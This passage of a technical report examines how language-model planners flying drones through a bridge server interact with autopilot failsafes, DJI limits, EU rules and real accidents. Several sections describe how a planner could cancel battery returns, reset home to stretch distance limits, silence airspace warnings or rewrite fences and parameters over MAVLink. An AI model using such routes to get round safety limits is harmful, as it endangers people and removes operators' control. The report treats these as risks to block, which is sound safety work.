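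Ramos Silva and Burke tested this with a simulated survey of 16 waypoints, about 4.8 kilometres long, at a reduced speed of 3 m/s. The flight lasted 37.8 minutes. Partway through, they destroyed the client, and no client was connected for 4 minutes. The drone completed all 19 mission items, including the takeoff and the return. A repeat flight took 37.7 minutes.

The client in this test was a script, not a language model. When models supervised a similar long survey, only three of nine scored trials passed. The 37.8-minute flight also took place before the team had its full recording system, so its figures come from the server's own records. The shorter survey described earlier is better documented. In that flight, a new client rejoined the same mission when it was 96% complete.

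Both tests cut the connection between client and server but left the server connected to the autopilot. They show that a stored mission doesn't need the client, but they didn't trigger the autopilot's link-loss failsafe. Ramos Silva and Burke rely on that failsafe if the server loses its link to the drone. If the operator has disabled the failsafe, DroneServer has no replacement that could reach the drone.

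Continuing the flight was also risky, because nobody could have used that client to stop the survey if a helicopter had approached during those 4 minutes. Managed missions don't include information such as air traffic or weather, and no model revises the route in flight.

### Twenty-five per cent or 0.25?

While a managed mission runs, DroneServer orders a return at 25% battery and a landing at 10%, without waiting for a model. These rules could protect the drone while no client is connected, but a mismatch in units would have disabled them.

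DroneServer reads the battery through MavSDK, a software library for MAVLink. The library's documentation gives the remaining charge as a fraction between 0 and 1, so the server's thresholds were 0.25 and 0.10. On ArduPilot's Copter 4.5.7, however, the library reported 77.0 for a battery at 77%. At 25% charge it would report 25.0, a hundred times the 0.25 threshold for returning. Ramos Silva and Burke write that no automatic battery action would ever trigger.

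They found the mismatch while adding battery checks before flights. DroneServer now converts the reading to a single scale, and a test covers both conventions. A reading of exactly 1 means 100% on one scale and 1% on the other, so a server that infers the scale only from the size of the number could report a nearly empty battery as full.

The unit mismatch would have let a drone fly until its battery was empty, but the team also found an error that keeps a drone on the ground. If nobody had calibrated the battery, one of the server's tools could substitute an invented estimate of 10%, which contributed to some models' refusals to fly.

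The autopilot's battery failsafe doesn't use the server's converted number, so the mismatch wouldn't have disabled it. That is a good reason to enable it even when a bridge server has its own battery rules. The operator can also test the server's rules by draining a simulated battery and checking that the return starts at the intended level.

### Who can cancel a failsafe?

As with a fence breach, a mode change can usually cancel these failsafes. In the table, the bridge server acts as the ground station, and the pilot has a separate remote control.

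| Failsafe | Pilot | Bridge server |
|---|---|---|
| PX4 low-battery return | Mode switch; stick movement may not work | Mode change, in most cases |
| PX4 lost remote control | Only once the radio reconnects | Mode change |
| PX4 lost ground station | Mode switch | Only once it reconnects |
| PX4 lost external control | Mode switch | Mode change, if still connected |
| Copter low-battery return | Probably a mode switch | Probably a mode change |
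| Copter lost ground station | Mode switch | Only once it reconnects |

PX4 normally lets the pilot take over during a return by moving the sticks, unless the active failsafe prevents it. PX4's *Return Mode*, which describes an older release, lists a critical battery failsafe as the exception. In version 1.18, the stick must also move quickly enough. At the default setting, pushing it halfway in about half a second works, but holding it still in a new position has no effect. Switching modes is therefore more reliable.

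Copter stays in its failsafe mode after a lost ground station reconnects. A drone that was hovering in Loiter and has started to return continues home. To get back to Loiter, a pilot whose mode switch is still set to Loiter has to move the switch to another position and back. The reconnected ground station can also change the mode, so a planner can resume its flight as soon as the link recovers, even if the link is about to fail again.

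Cancelling a battery return is more dangerous because the battery doesn't recover. Suppose PX4 turns the drone back at 60% in the downwind example, and the planner treats the mode change as a fault. The planner restarts the mission because part of the survey is unfinished and 60% looks like plenty. The documentation doesn't specify whether the distance-aware return can trigger again after an override. If it can't, the next automatic return comes at the fixed level of 10%, when the drone can no longer get home.

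If the planner cancels a low-battery return, the drone will still land when the battery reaches a lower threshold (PX4's emergency level or ArduPilot's critical threshold), provided the operator has configured that action. It may land in a poor spot, but it comes down under power. To avoid this forced landing, the bridge server can block the planner from leaving a battery return except to land sooner. The pilot can still override the return with the mode switch, for example if the return path leads into a ridge.

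## What do DJI and other commercial drones enforce?

DJI, a Chinese maker of ready-to-fly drones, limits how high and how far its aircraft can fly. The aircraft also react automatically to obstacles, a low battery and a lost link. Most of these protections keep working when another company's program flies the drone, but the program can change several of them or switch them off. DJI has, however, turned its no-fly zones into warnings, so a drone with current zone data will usually fly into restricted airspace if told to.

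### How another program flies a DJI drone

DJI drones run the company's own firmware, and a bridge server would reach it through one of two software development kits. The Mobile SDK is for apps on a phone or remote controller, and the Payload SDK is for a computer attached to the drone. According to DJI's *Mobile SDK Introduction*, an app can command a flight by starting a mission or by sending "virtual stick" commands that imitate a pilot's stick movements. The Payload SDK has a similar joystick function that accepts positions, speeds or tilt angles.

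According to DJI's *Flight Control*, commands from a Payload SDK program have no effect until the program obtains control authority. The pilot can take control back by pressing pause, starting a return to home or switching the flight mode on the remote. DJI wrote these rules for programs in general, but they should also apply to a language model, since its commands would reach the drone through such a program.

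### Height and distance

According to DJI's *FlightControllerKey*, an app can set the maximum height only within a range that it can read but not change. In *MSDK V5 Mini 3 Pro EU 120m altitude limit ?*, a user of the third-party app Dronelink said their drone had stopped climbing at 120 metres and asked how to go higher. DJI's support staff answered that 120 metres is the top of the range for the Mini 3 series. Flying higher, up to 1,500 metres, requires a certificate that lifts the restriction.

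The distance limit is weaker because an app can switch it off. When it is on, a virtual-stick program loses control before the drone reaches the limit. Glass asked DJI about this in *Virtual stick control disengages with NEAR_BOUNDARY before reaching DistanceLimit*, after tests with a Mavic 3T, and support staff replied that the buffer is usually 30 metres. With a limit of 500 metres, the program can therefore fly the drone only to about 470. PX4's ordinary fence has no such buffer, and the drone in the earlier example needed roughly 30 metres to stop from 12 m/s.

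The distance limit is measured from the home position, which an app can also change. Suppose a planner flies a drone 400 metres north with a 500-metre limit, then resets home to the drone's current location. The permitted circle would probably move too, letting the drone continue to nearly 900 metres from the launch point. A later low-battery return would take the drone to a point 400 metres from the person who launched it. A bridge server should prevent the planner from changing either the limit or the home position.

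Two smaller limits also apply to programs. DJI's *class VirtualStickRange* caps commanded climbs and descents at 6 metres per second, but a drone mistakenly told to descend at that speed still drops 30 metres in 5 seconds. In *Indoor/No GPS height limited to 5m when using DJI SDK Air 2s*, a developer reported that a drone without satellite reception would not fly above 5 metres under a third-party app, even with the height limit set to 500. Opening DJI's own app removed the restriction until the drone restarted.

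### Obstacle sensing

Obstacle sensing can catch mistakes that a geofence would not, such as flying into the side of a building. If the drone detects an obstacle while a Payload SDK program is in control, the drone carries out its preset avoidance behaviour. But the same program can separately turn off sensing in the horizontal, upward and downward directions.

Even when obstacle avoidance is on, the cameras miss some objects. DJI's *Flight Controller* lists those that are small, very narrow or too plain for the software to pick out visual features, which could include a power line or a blank white wall. The drone may also miss an object that is too close, too far away or outside the view of either camera.

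### Low battery and landing

DJI's low-battery return accounts for the drone's position, as PX4's distance-aware return does. When the battery has just enough charge to fly home, the app shows a prompt about whether to return, and the drone goes home if nobody responds within 10 seconds. An app can respond to the prompt itself or disable the feature, although DJI advises against disabling it.

A fast hosted model used as the planner could cancel the return before a person had read the message. A slow model on a laptop would probably respond only after the drone had turned back.

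DJI triggers this return only once per flight. If the user cancels it, the next protection is a second return at the severe low-battery threshold, 10% by default. That is far too late for a flight like the earlier downwind example. DJI warns that after a cancellation the drone may run short of power on the way back and have to land, and that the user may lose it. An app can't change the severe threshold on the Matrice 30 series.

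During an automatic landing, the drone can stop less than a metre above the ground and wait for confirmation, which a program can send. The Payload SDK also has a forced landing, which is faster and ignores the condition of the surface, so a planner with access to it could put the drone down on water or a sloping roof.

### When the remote or the program disconnects

If the remote control disconnects while a Payload SDK program has authority, the drone continues its flight without reacting, and the pilot can no longer interrupt it. When the remote reconnects, the program keeps control until the pilot takes it back.

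The table gives DJI's documented responses to other events in that situation, with the remote disconnected and the program in control.

| Event | Matrice 300 and 350 | Matrice 30, Mavic 3E and 3T |
|---|---|---|
| Program crashes or disconnects | Preset failsafe; authority stays with the program | Lost-link action; authority switches |
| Low battery | Preset return or landing; authority stays with the program | Preset return or landing; authority switches |
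| Obstacle detected | Preset avoidance; authority stays with the program | Same |
| Restricted zone ahead | Drone stays out and ignores joystick commands; it has to return home | Same, but authority switches |
| Satellite positioning lost | Hovers by camera, and drifts if the cameras fail too | Same |

DJI's page contradicts itself about whether the program keeps authority over the larger Matrice models during a low-battery return. According to the table, it does, but a list above the table includes that return among the events that switch authority. The Payload SDK has a command to cancel a return, so an operator should test whether the program can still use it during a low-battery return.

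As with MAVLink heartbeats, none of these reactions covers a language model that stops answering while the program around it keeps running.

### From no-fly zones to warnings

DJI's map of airspace zones is called GEO, for Geospatial Environment Online. The company introduced it in 2013, though no law required it. According to an older manual for the DJI Matrice 200 V2, the drone might be unable to take off, have a lower ceiling or land by itself, depending on the zone. DJI's developer pages add that the landing begins after a countdown, and that the pilot can steer the drone sideways around obstacles but can't stop the descent.

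On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its own zone data in the United States with data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) (DJI, 2025). Former no-fly zones became "enhanced warning zones", where the app displays an alert but the drone keeps flying. DJI had made the same change in the UK, Belgium, Germany and France in January 2024 and in Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June. It scheduled the remaining EU countries for January 2025.

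DJI extended the change to every remaining market in November 2025, and to agricultural drones from December (DJI, 2025). It planned to close its service for requesting unlocks in early 2026. The developer pages still describe drones that stop at a restricted zone, but few such zones remain in the new data. Drones with older data may still stop, since US users had to connect to the internet and tap "Update" to get the new version. Two drones of the same model could therefore respond differently to the same destination.

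DJI's main reason is that regulators hold the operator responsible for where a drone flies. The company also points to Remote ID, a system in which the drone broadcasts its identity. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, told The Verge that this gives authorities the tools to enforce existing rules. In a follow-up article, DJI added that the old system delayed public safety agencies and businesses, because a pilot could get instant FAA approval to fly near an airport and then have to wait while DJI reviewed a separate unlock request by hand.

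Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected to the change in posts quoted in Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). He wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had "contributed significantly to aviation safety". He expected the change to matter most for pilots who know little about airspace restrictions.

Neither side published figures in these exchanges. DJI claims that the European change produced "no evidence of increased risk", but doesn't explain how it looked for any. Engadget also mentions a DJI drone under 250 grams that damaged a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles the week before the US update, so the update can't have caused the collision. The collision still exposes a weakness in DJI's argument, because owners can switch off Remote ID on drones that weigh so little, and the FBI had to look for the pilot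 by other means.

Schulman's argument is the stronger one when a language model chooses the destination. Remote ID can help the authorities find an operator after a flight, and that may deter a person from entering an airport's airspace, but it doesn't stop a drone from flying there because a planner got a coordinate wrong. A blocked zone would stop that flight even if nobody was paying attention.

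### What EU rules require

The EU sorts drones into classes, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Annex to Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* lists what each class must have. The table adds class C5 from imibo's *Regulation 2020/1058 amending Regulation 2019/945 introducting two new UAS classes*.

| Class | Mass | Height limit | Geo-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Under 250 g | 120 m above takeoff | Not required |
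| C1 | Under 900 g, or low impact energy | 120 m, or a value the pilot selects | Must warn |
| C2 | Under 4 kg | As C1 | Must warn |
| C3 | Under 25 kg | As C1 | Must warn |
| C4 | Under 25 kg | None | Not required |
| C5 | As C3 | None | Optional |

The annex sets no maximum for the selectable height in classes C1 to C3, so a class label doesn't guarantee that 120 metres is the highest setting a program could choose.

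Geo-awareness means that the drone system can load official zone data and warn the pilot about a possible breach. It must also warn when the position estimate is too poor for the function to work. It doesn't have to block the flight. If the manufacturer has fitted a blocking function, the annex requires that the function not make the flight less safe and that it inform the pilot when it acts. iTeh's *Aerospace series* (2026), a summary of the European technical standard for geo-awareness, likewise describes geofencing as optional.

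For C1 to C3 drones, the battery rule also requires only a warning, early enough for the pilot to land safely. Manufacturers can choose whether to add an automatic return. If the link is lost, the drone must have a predictable way to reconnect or to end the flight in a way that reduces the risk to other people. C4 drones can't have automatic flight beyond stabilisation and some help after a lost link, which rules out a planner.

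### When zone data is missing or old

Warnings depend on current zone data as much as blocks do. Apps built with the Mobile SDK don't get automatic updates to DJI's zone database. To comply with the rules in the EU, users of these apps have to import the official zone file and send it to the drone.

The SDK reports whether the data needs importing or sending, but its "up to date" status means only that the drone and the app have the same data. An app that imported a six-month-old file would apparently get that status too, so a bridge server should check the file's date.

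A collision near New York on the evening of 21 September 2017 showed several such gaps at once. A DJI Phantom 4 hit a US Army Black Hawk helicopter about 300 feet (90 metres) above the water near Hoffman Island. A person was flying the drone for fun, without a language model. The collision dented a rotor blade and left a motor and part of an arm from the drone in the helicopter, which landed safely.

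Two temporary flight restrictions banned drones from the area that evening, one for the United Nations General Assembly and the other for the president's movements. The pilot did not know about either one. He told investigators that he relied on DJI's app to check whether he could fly, and the app had given no warning.

The *Aviation Investigation Final Report* from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, explains why. In August, a fault prevented some authorised users from unlocking temporary zones. DJI responded by switching off all temporary-restriction data, without notifying users, so that firefighters and others could fly. It restored the data in October. The pilot's tablet also had no mobile connection, so he probably wouldn't have received the restrictions at the launch site even if the service had been running.

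The NTSB found that the probable cause of the collision was the pilot's failure to see and avoid the helicopter, not the missing data. He couldn't see it because he had deliberately flown the drone 2.5 miles (4 kilometres) away, out of his sight. His incomplete knowledge of the rules contributed.

The drone's other protections would not have prevented the collision either. The drone was below the usual 400-foot legal limit and was already flying home, because the pilot had pressed the return button about a minute earlier. The investigators found no fault in the drone that affected the flight.

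A planner could repeat the pilot's mistake of treating the absence of a warning as permission. An empty list of zones can mean either that the airspace is open or that nobody has loaded the data, and the bridge server has to determine which before takeoff.

### What a planner can assume

Suppose a person asks a planner to film a warehouse from a height of 60 metres. The warehouse is 300 metres away, inside an airport's controlled airspace. The DJI drone has current zone data, a full battery, a 120-metre height limit and a 500-metre distance limit. The flight is within both limits, so the drone takes off and enters the airspace.

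The only response is an enhanced warning, which the Mobile SDK sends to the app. If a bridge server has replaced the usual app and doesn't pass the warning on, no person sees it. One SDK command also suppresses the warnings for all enhanced warning zones until the drone restarts.

The server therefore has to block unauthorised flights itself. It can request the zones within 50 kilometres, compare them with the planned route, and hold the flight until a person confirms that they have authorisation. It should also withhold the command that silences the warnings.

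On a DJI drone, the top of the height range reliably limits the planner. Obstacle sensing and the low-battery return are reliable only if the server has confirmed that they are on and prevents the planner from disabling or cancelling them. The pilot may be unable to intervene, because the remote may have disconnected without the drone reacting.

Drones from other makers may lack even the fixed height range. DeltaQuad's ceiling, for instance, is off by default. *Document Structure*, the contents page of Autel Robotics' developer guide, lists tutorials on obstacle avoidance and waypoint missions but none on height or distance limits. A bridge server that supports several makers' drones should read each aircraft's active limits before takeoff and block takeoff if the aircraft reports none.

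## How have return-to-home and battery failsafes failed in real accidents?

Even a correctly configured failsafe can fail in flight. In accidents between 2018 and 2024, a compass error left a drone unable to fly home, battery readings overstated the remaining charge, wind overpowered hundreds of drones at once, and a positioning error moved a drone show's geofence towards the audience. People or scripts commanded all of these flights, so the accidents are direct evidence about failsafes, but we can only infer how a language model would have handled the same failures.

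### A compass error at Wallsend

On 13 December 2019, a pilot and an observer were surveying a construction site at Wallsend in north-east England with a DJI M600 Pro, a six-rotor drone that weighed 12.8 kg with its camera. The drone was flying a stored route automatically. When it was about 20 metres above the ground, the controller displayed a GPS-compass error, and the drone stopped climbing and drifted downwind at about 13 knots (6.7 metres per second).

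In an accident described in the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *DJI M600 Pro* (2020), the pilot selected return to home several times, but the drone kept drifting. According to the report, the drone needs both satellite positioning and a compass heading to navigate. When the two disagreed, it switched to attitude mode, in which it stays level and holds its altitude but not its position. Return to home doesn't work in that mode.

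Within about ten seconds the drone was out of sight behind a line of trees. It flew on over an industrial area at a constant altitude while the ground rose beneath it. After 75 seconds it hit the roof of a house and fell into the back garden, damaging its propellers, arms and camera lens. Nobody was in the garden. The AAIB used an industrial safety calculator to estimate that an object of more than 2 kg falling from that roof could kill someone wearing a hard hat.

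The radio link worked throughout, and the AAIB concluded that the drone would have responded to the control sticks, but nobody moved them. The same pilot had landed the drone safely after a similar failure some weeks earlier, when the pilot was already flying with the sticks. Neither crew member had practised handling emergencies since training in 2018. The AAIB recommended that the UK regulator require commercial operators to practise this routinely.

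A planner could have received the same error message, but its usual commands would have been no more useful than the return button, because flying to a coordinate also requires position and heading. The planner would have had to use virtual-stick commands and choose a direction with an unreliable compass and no view of the drone.

PX4 and Copter respond to a lost position by landing or descending, so they depend less on a person. If the M600 had descended at 1 metre per second, it would have reached the ground in 20 seconds, after drifting about 130 metres. It would have come down short of the housing estate, which was 300 metres from the takeoff point, but probably outside the construction site.

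A DJI Phantom 4 Pro failed similarly in Rugby on 25 November 2021. The pilot, who had no observer, looked down to read two messages and couldn't find the drone again. One message reported that magnetic interference had removed the drone's heading reference and prompted the pilot to fly manually. The AAIB found that the missing heading also prevented the drone from responding to the return command. The messages would not have distracted a planner, but without a camera feed or an observer it couldn't have seen the drone either.

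The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) also distinguishes compass failures, after which switching to attitude mode may help a pilot regain control, from lost signals. When the signal is lost, the ATSB describes built-in features such as automatic return as the last remaining protection. A planner therefore needs to identify which failure has occurred before relying on an automatic return.

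### Batteries that showed 77% when nearly empty

On 4 September 2018, an emergency service was flying a DJI Matrice 210 quadcopter at Tilbury Docks in Essex. Its two batteries were new and showed a full charge. Six and a half minutes into the flight, with the drone 20 metres up, the pilot saw a battery error and pressed the home button. The drone did not appear to respond. A few seconds later its motors stopped and it fell onto a road, which left it unusable.

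In the accident described in the AAIB's *DJI Matrice 210* (2019), the drone's low-battery return and landing depended on the charge percentage, which still showed 77%. A separate voltage check detected low voltage nine seconds before the end of the flight, and the drone began an automatic landing three seconds later. The AAIB found that the voltage threshold was too low to leave enough power for the descent.

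The false percentage came from the way the batteries count charge:

new charge = previous charge + (current in − current out) × time / capacity

A battery in storage can produce a tiny voltage that this calculation counts as incoming current, and the error adds up over months. Suppose a battery holds 40% but its counter has drifted up to 80%. The charger adds 20 percentage points and stops because the counter reads 100%, though the battery holds only 60%. In flight, the counter will still show 40% when the battery is empty.

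At Tilbury, the counter fell from 100% to 77% over the whole flight. If it measured the in-flight current correctly, the batteries delivered only about a quarter of their rated charge before the power failed.

The batteries had a correction for this error, but the default setting disabled it. DJI knew about the setting and did not change it because it expected the false current to be small. An update in August 2018 was supposed to turn the correction on, and the Tilbury batteries had that update. DJI later found that some batteries had not set an internal flag that the update needed. Another update in November forced the correction on.

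The AAIB investigated three more Matrice 210 accidents with the same cause that year:

- At Keith in Aberdeenshire, the motors stopped 17 seconds after an automatic landing began, when the drone was still 25 metres up, as the AAIB reports.
- In the centre of Manchester, a drone fell from a hover 260 feet (79 metres) above its takeoff point. The controller showed 12 minutes and 9 seconds of flight time remaining, according to the AAIB, and the drone hit nobody.
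- During a training flight, a drone fell 4 metres with 75% showing. The AAIB notes that it had the latest aircraft and battery firmware.

None of the pilots could have landed safely in the time available. At Tilbury, the pilot would have had to descend 20 metres in the nine seconds after the low voltage appeared, an average of 2.2 metres per second, with the batteries already failing. The crew had protected people there by closing off the area before takeoff to keep at least 50 metres between the drone and anyone not involved in the operation.

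A planner that checked only the battery percentage would have had no reason to turn back. A bridge server with its own 25% return rule would not have helped either, because it would have used the same false figure as the drone. This fault would therefore have disabled both layers of protection, unlike the unit error in DroneServer.

A voltage check before takeoff would have shown that the Tilbury batteries weren't full. They started the flight at 22.5 volts, when full ones normally measure 26.3. The AAIB warns that voltage is a poor way to predict remaining flight time because it doesn't fall steadily, but it can show that a supposedly full battery isn't full. A bridge server could check the voltage and block arming if it is too low for the reported charge. DJI added a related check in November 2018. The aircraft now estimates the charge itself and starts a return or landing if the battery's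 figure differs by more than 10% at the trigger points.

Operators also had trouble confirming that they had the fix. Each set of batteries needed its own update, and one of DJI's two apps couldn't display the battery's firmware version. A server that checks only the aircraft's firmware could therefore approve a drone with faulty batteries.

### Wind over Melbourne's harbour

On 14 July 2023, an operator launched 500 small quadcopters, Damoda Newton V2.2s weighing 725 grams each, for a light show over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne. Each drone automatically followed its own stored list of timed waypoints while a pilot supervised from a laptop. Of the 500 drones, 427 ended up in the water, and divers recovered 236 of them.

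The manufacturer's wind limit for the drones was 8 metres per second. According to the ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the crew's last ground reading was 7 metres per second, taken 13 minutes before launch. The pilot had pointed out that nobody had measured the wind at the height of the show. The drones reported 8 metres per second ten seconds after the launch command and 9.9 ten seconds later. The figure rose to 18.5 as they moved out over the harbour.

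Drones that crossed the geofence should have returned to the launch site automatically, and shut down their motors if they stayed outside. At least 11 breached the fence. But a drone needs enough power to fly back against the wind. One with a top airspeed of 15 metres per second, trying to return into an 18.5 metre-per-second wind, would move backwards at 3.5 metres per second.

Even staying in one place can take more power than a drone has. A multirotor leans into the wind to hold its position, so only part of its thrust carries its weight. If θ is the angle of the lean, level flight requires

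thrust = weight / cos θ.

Some of the Melbourne drones leaned as far as 53° with their throttles at 100%. At that angle, only about 60% of a drone's thrust acts upward, so they would have needed thrust equal to about 1.7 times their weight to avoid sinking.

Thirty-two seconds after the swarm started moving towards the show area, the pilot tried to make all the drones hold position. The first command failed because the pilot had not selected any drones. The second, five seconds later, reached every drone that was still connected, but the wind was too strong for them to hold position. The copilot took control of one drone that was flying away and shut off its motors.

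In its summary, the ATSB attributes most of the descents to failsafe modes. But it also reports the manufacturer's analysis, which found that most drones were still in the commanded hold and descended because their motors couldn't provide enough lift. The manufacturer's explanation fits the ground station's recording, which shows most drones in the hold when the station lost contact with them. However, the manufacturer had flight logs only from drones that had stayed out of the water, so the evidence about the lost ones comes mainly from the ground station.

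Commanding the whole swarm to return might have been no better. The drones had no obstacle sensors, and the ATSB says returning them all together was likely to cause multiple collisions. The best time to intervene was before the drones left the launch area, or before launch. The operator's wind plan included sending up a single drone to measure the wind, but neither pilot knew about that option.

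The pilots also didn't know that the ground-control screen displayed the wind speed at the drones. It appeared as a number in the upper corner, with no alarm to warn them when it passed the limit. The pilot told investigators that they would probably have stopped the show if they had noticed the number. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add an alert.

A language-model planner would have had an advantage over the pilot here if its bridge server passed on both the wind speed and the 8 metre-per-second limit. It would not have had to brief the support crew or answer the client's messages, which repeatedly interrupted the pilot. But if the server left out the wind speed, the planner would have been as unaware as the crew. Comparing the wind speed with the limit doesn't require a language model. PX4's high-wind failsafe can do it if the operator turns it on, and a server could refuse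 to start the next part of a mission when the measured wind exceeds the limit.

The wind also made the safety zone around the show too small. The crew's fence left 47 to 54 metres between the drones and the nearest public jetty, but the ATSB calculated that containing a drone at full speed, with a tailwind of twice the limit, would have required more than 100 metres.

### A misplaced show centre in Orlando

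Of these cases, the Orlando accident most resembles a return to the wrong home position, although the problem wasn't a failed return. On 21 December 2024, Sky Elements launched a show of 500 Uvify IFO quadcopters, each weighing about 1 kg, beside Lake Eola. The drones followed programmed paths positioned according to a show centre and heading that the pilot had entered in the software.

Both entries were wrong, the centre by 5 metres and the heading by about 7°, according to WFTV's *NTSB* (2026), a local television station's account of the US investigators' final report. Together, these errors moved the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators. The effect of a rotation grows with distance from its centre, so an error of 7° moves a point 100 metres away by about 12 metres.

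Several drones crossed paths during takeoff and collided. The one that injured a seven-year-old boy had climbed to about 138 feet (42 metres) and hovered briefly. It then descended, reached speeds of up to 66 mph (29.5 metres per second), crossed the geofence and hit him at about 45 mph (20 metres per second). He needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

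The fence should have kept the drones a safe distance from the audience, but the rotation moved the fence too, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. The pilot's laptop also had an old fence buffer of 5 metres instead of the company's new standard of 1 metre, which put the boundary even closer to the spectators.

A fence that close to the audience could do little against a drone at that speed. Even an undamaged drone decelerating at 3 metres per second squared would need about 145 metres to stop from 29.5 metres per second.

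The NTSB's preliminary and final reports on the failed launch differ somewhat. The preliminary report includes the operator's finding that a file containing the final flight paths had not reached the drones. According to WFTV's account of the final report, a change to the show centre reached only 498 of the 500 drones, leaving two with different positions. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the actual launch location.

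The pilot let the show continue after losing 43 drones, judging that a pause would take several steps and could create new hazards. The remaining drones finished the show and landed without another incident. A planner that sent every drone home after the first collisions could have caused more, although the outcome doesn't prove that continuing was safer.

A planner would also have had trouble noticing the original mistake. If it read the show centre from the software and checked the drones' planned paths against that same centre, the two could match even though both were in the wrong place. It would have needed an independent measurement, such as the drones' satellite positions on the ground. A bridge server could compare those positions with the planned launch grid and block takeoff if they differed by several metres. It could also require all 500 drones to confirm the same version of the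 flight plan.

Sky Elements now has a person check the settings independently. FOX 35 Orlando reports that since the accident the company has required two certified pilots at each show, signed checklists and locked flight settings. The pilot, who had flown about 300 shows, told investigators that another five or ten minutes to repeat the checklist might have prevented the accident. A planner could repeat the checklist quickly, but it would also repeat any wrong reference the checklist contained.

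### Automatic paths that met an obstacle

The closest of these cases to the earlier example of a drone that flies home into a ridge, though not a match, involved a DJI Phantom 4 Pro surveying in Worcester on 17 June 2018. The pilot received an unexpected "LANDING" warning, then several other warnings, and the drone went into a hover. The AAIB (2019) reports that the pilot tried several times to take control but couldn't. The drone then descended into a building and was extensively damaged.

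In this accident, the automatic landing moved the drone from a hover into a building instead of bringing it down to a clear surface, and the pilot's attempts to intervene had no effect. A planner could have sent more commands, but nothing suggests that the drone would have accepted them, since it didn't respond to the pilot. The operator could have reduced the danger only before takeoff, by keeping the survey route away from buildings.

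A return can also meet a moving obstacle, as it did in the 2017 helicopter collision.

### How many decisions would a planner have had?

The time between a warning and the loss of the drone was often short, but sometimes long enough for a language model to make a decision. The following table divides the time available in four accidents by the median decision times in the DroneServer trials. These medians were 0.65 to 3.05 seconds for hosted models and 14.5 to 35.3 seconds for models on a laptop. The last two columns count complete decisions and exclude the time needed to send commands and receive replies.

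| Accident | Time available | Hosted model | Laptop model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallsend | About 10 s from the error until the drone was out of sight | 3 to 15 | 0 |
| Tilbury | 9 s from low voltage to power loss | 2 to 13 | 0 |
| Keith | 17 s from the start of the landing to power loss | 5 to 26 | 0 or 1 |
| Melbourne | 46 s from reaching the wind limit to leaving the launch area | 15 to 70 | 1 to 3 |

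In Melbourne, a hosted planner that had the wind reading would have had time to stop the drones from moving out over the harbour. At Wallsend, it would have had time to act but probably no suitable command to send. At Tilbury and Keith, even an immediate decision would have come too late because the batteries were almost empty.

The Orlando drone is harder to place in the table because the accounts don't give the time between its first fault and the injury. An object dropped from 42 metres takes about 3 seconds to reach the ground, so the slowest hosted models might not have completed one decision during the fall.

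A more recent accident shows that even a correct and quick response may not be enough. On 1 June 2026, a police DJI Matrice 300 was flying over West Bridgford in Nottinghamshire, about 380 feet (116 metres) up and 355 metres away, when its controller displayed a warning to land and check the motor arms. According to UKNIP's *Police Drone Plunges 380ft onto Residential Street in Nottinghamshire* (2026), the pilot began flying it back, but nine seconds later more warnings appeared and it began to spin out of control. It would have had to fly at about 39 metres per second to get home in that time. A motor arm had folded because nobody had secured it properly, which neither a return-to-home failsafe nor a faster planner could have fixed.

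These estimates also assume that the planner is waiting for warnings, but a model that has uploaded a mission may be inactive until the host program calls it again. Unless the bridge server detected the warning and started a new turn, the planner would lose part of the available time before it received the warning.

### What accident reports leave out

Investigators rarely write a report when a drone runs low on battery, flies home and lands, so their reports can't show how often failsafes work. A type of drone that failed on 5 out of 100 returns could have the same number of accident reports as one that failed on 5 out of 100,000.

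The cases also can't show which cause is most common. The four battery accidents in 2018 involved one model of drone and one fault, so counting them as independent failures would make bad batteries look more typical than they are. The light shows are unusual because a single mistake affected hundreds of drones flying close together. A planner flying one drone over a field wouldn't face the same risk of collision or have the same crowd below.

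Several of the technical explanations rely on the manufacturers' own analysis. DJI analysed the Wallsend flight log and identified the battery fault, but nobody found the source of the interference there. Damoda analysed the Melbourne data. The investigators checked some of the evidence themselves. The AAIB confirmed from the recorded data that low voltage had triggered the Tilbury landing, and the ATSB ruled out false satellite signals by comparing the drones' reported positions with camera footage.

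The comparison with language models is also incomplete because it considers only accidents that people failed to prevent. It leaves out flights on which a pilot noticed a strange sound, a bank of cloud or a child running towards the landing place and brought the drone down early, because those flights produced no accident report. A planner that depends on telemetry might have missed all of these signs.

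## Can the language model change the autopilot's safety settings?

A planner can change the autopilot's safety settings if its bridge server passes the request on. MAVLink carries parameter writes and fence uploads over the same connection as flight commands, and by default neither PX4 nor ArduPilot restricts who may send them. A 50-metre fence therefore limits the planner only if the planner cannot change it.

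### Flying and configuring over one connection

A ground-control program uses MAVLink to set up a drone as well as to fly it. It changes a parameter by sending the name and new value, and it uploads fence shapes the same way it uploads a mission. According to ArduPilot, a separate MAVLink command can turn the fence on or off. Operators need these functions before a flight, and a bridge server has them too because it connects to the autopilot as a ground station.

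PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* warns that any device able to send messages over an unsecured link can change any flight parameter, replace the mission, read and write files, and run shell commands. PX4 can't tell a legitimate ground station from any other sender on such a link. Ramos Silva and Burke found that their own PX4 simulator accepted commands from the open internet until they closed off its network.

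A changed setting can also outlast the flight, whereas a misplaced waypoint affects only that mission. If a planner raises the fence radius from 50 to 500 metres, the autopilot stores the new value, and a person who flies the drone the next day has a much wider fence than they expect.

Some parameters outside the fence group still affect the fence. For example, raising the speed limit from 5 to 12 m/s adds about 20 metres to the overshoot at a deceleration of 3 m/s², without changing any fence setting. ArduPilot parameters also set what the switches on the pilot's remote control do, including a switch for the fence. A mistaken write to one of these parameters could leave the pilot with a switch that no longer does what they expect.

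### What the autopilots restrict by default

| Restriction | PX4 | ArduPilot |
|---|---|---|
| By sender | None until someone installs a signing key | None until someone sets up signing |
| By parameter | None unless the firmware build contains a read-only list | No general list documented |
| While armed | Refuses changes to the signing key; no general block on parameter writes documented | No general block on parameter writes documented |

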